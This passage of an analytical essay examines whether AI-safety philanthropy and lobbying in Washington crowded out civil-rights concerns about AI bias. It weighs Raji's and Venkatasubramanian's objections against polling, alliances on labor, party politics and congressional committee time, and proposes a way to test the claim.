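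Opponents say that the safety movement created some of this concern. In NBC News's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, the writer Schachtel claims that members of the Center for AI Safety founded Humans First as a Trojan horse for conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes another accusation, that the movement hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". If Schachtel is right, one group had help from people outside the right, but that would not explain why DeSantis, Cox or the Institute for Family Studies took up the issue.

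The new activity does not settle the argument between Muehlhauser and his critics. Conservative groups appeared once voters and politicians cared, which suggests that their number was not fixed. But interest grew so much that nobody can tell how many would have formed in 2022 if Good Ventures had offered money. A third explanation, the standard Muehlhauser used, may matter more than either side allowed. He was looking for opportunities that seemed valuable "from an AI GCR perspective", meaning that they would reduce global catastrophic risks. A group worried about children and chatbots would probably have fallen short of that standard, whatever its politics and whoever was paying.

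### The crowding-out objection

The same standard left out civil rights groups. Open Philanthropy had supported grassroots campaigns on criminal justice, but none of its main AI grantees in Washington was a civil rights organization.

Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued mainly that the focus on catastrophe drew attention away from other problems, rather than that their side went unfunded. In Politico's 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Raji said the fixation on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing. She listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as the neglected problems, and expected the wrong diagnosis to produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Venkatasubramanian called the catastrophic claims "speculative science fiction" and asked what they were based on and how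 likely they were.

His argument about Congress's short attention span does not depend on whether warnings of a remote catastrophe are well founded. If lawmakers give technology only "one shot", even a well-founded warning could displace a law against discrimination in hiring software, because both need the same committee's time.

In late September 2023 civil society groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about the problems that existing AI systems pose for civil rights. The organizers included Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union, Data for Black Lives and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, attended. Unlike Horizon, however, these groups did not have fellows working in the offices of the three senators on whom Chuck Schumer relied for AI legislation. Raji thought their loose alliance was badly outmatched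 in money and organization.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as AI's other effects. A CSET spokesperson pointed out that some of its researchers emphasized real-world harms in addition to long-term risks. This is a good answer about research, since a think tank can hire another analyst, but a weaker one about Congress, where committee time is limited.

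Open Philanthropy's money probably displaced little funding for civil rights groups, because it would not otherwise have gone to them. Any crowding out would have to happen through legislators' time, and even there the effect could go either way. For example, congressional staff might spend 100 hours on AI, 60 of them on present harms. If warnings about catastrophe raise the total to 200 hours and present harms get 80 of those, their share falls from 60% to 40%, but they gain 20 hours. If the total stays at 100 and their share falls to 40%, they lose 20 hours. Raji's complaint is right only in the second case, but the share falls to 40% in both, so the two cases can't be distinguished by shares alone.

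### What the evidence suggests

Public opinion data do not support crowding out, at least by 2026. In October David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, reported that 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. thezvi quotes these figures in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. They mean that at least 44% of voters held both beliefs. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, so interest in both subjects had plenty of room to grow.

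Labor has fared better than Raji's other subjects. In April, job loss was among the public's higher-ranked worries, and labor unions and a conservative think tank signed a joint declaration on AI along with Bannon, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that these allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Here, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about jobs helped each other.

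Civil rights groups have gained less from such alliances. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, divides AI politics into six camps, three of which spent substantial sums on the 2026 elections. The AI Ethics camp, which includes the groups concerned with bias, was not among them. This difference in spending supports Raji's point about unequal resources, but it does not show that anyone displaced those groups. In an earlier version of the guide, Gage also noted that "safety" means preventing extinction to one camp and preventing discrimination to another.

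Party politics may also explain why bias and discrimination are weak causes in AI policy. In the 2024 letters released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify policing and possibly censoring AI. Republicans won both chambers a few months later. A committee chairman who regards bias rules as censorship is unlikely to hold hearings on them, even if no one raises extinction risk. The funded groups could also lose some of the conservative allies they were late to find if they took up discrimination, whereas jobs and children's safety appeal to both parties.

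President Biden's 2023 executive order gives some support to the reply that both can be pursued. RAND had advised on the order's reporting rules for powerful models, but these left room for other work, since the order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions across various policy areas. But Raji and Venkatasubramanian were worried about Congress, which has to pass its laws through a few committees, whereas an administration can give separate tasks to separate agencies.

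A fair test would count AI bills and hearings by subject, in absolute numbers as well as shares, before and after 2023. It would also need a comparison group, because ChatGPT's release affected AI policy generally during the same period. One option is to compare congressional offices that took a fellow working on AI or biosecurity with similar offices that applied for one but did not get a match. If the offices with fellows later sponsored fewer bills on privacy or discrimination, Raji's objection would be much stronger. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young each hosted such a fellow in 2023, and their bills are public, but three offices are too few to separate the effect of a fellow from a senator's own interests.
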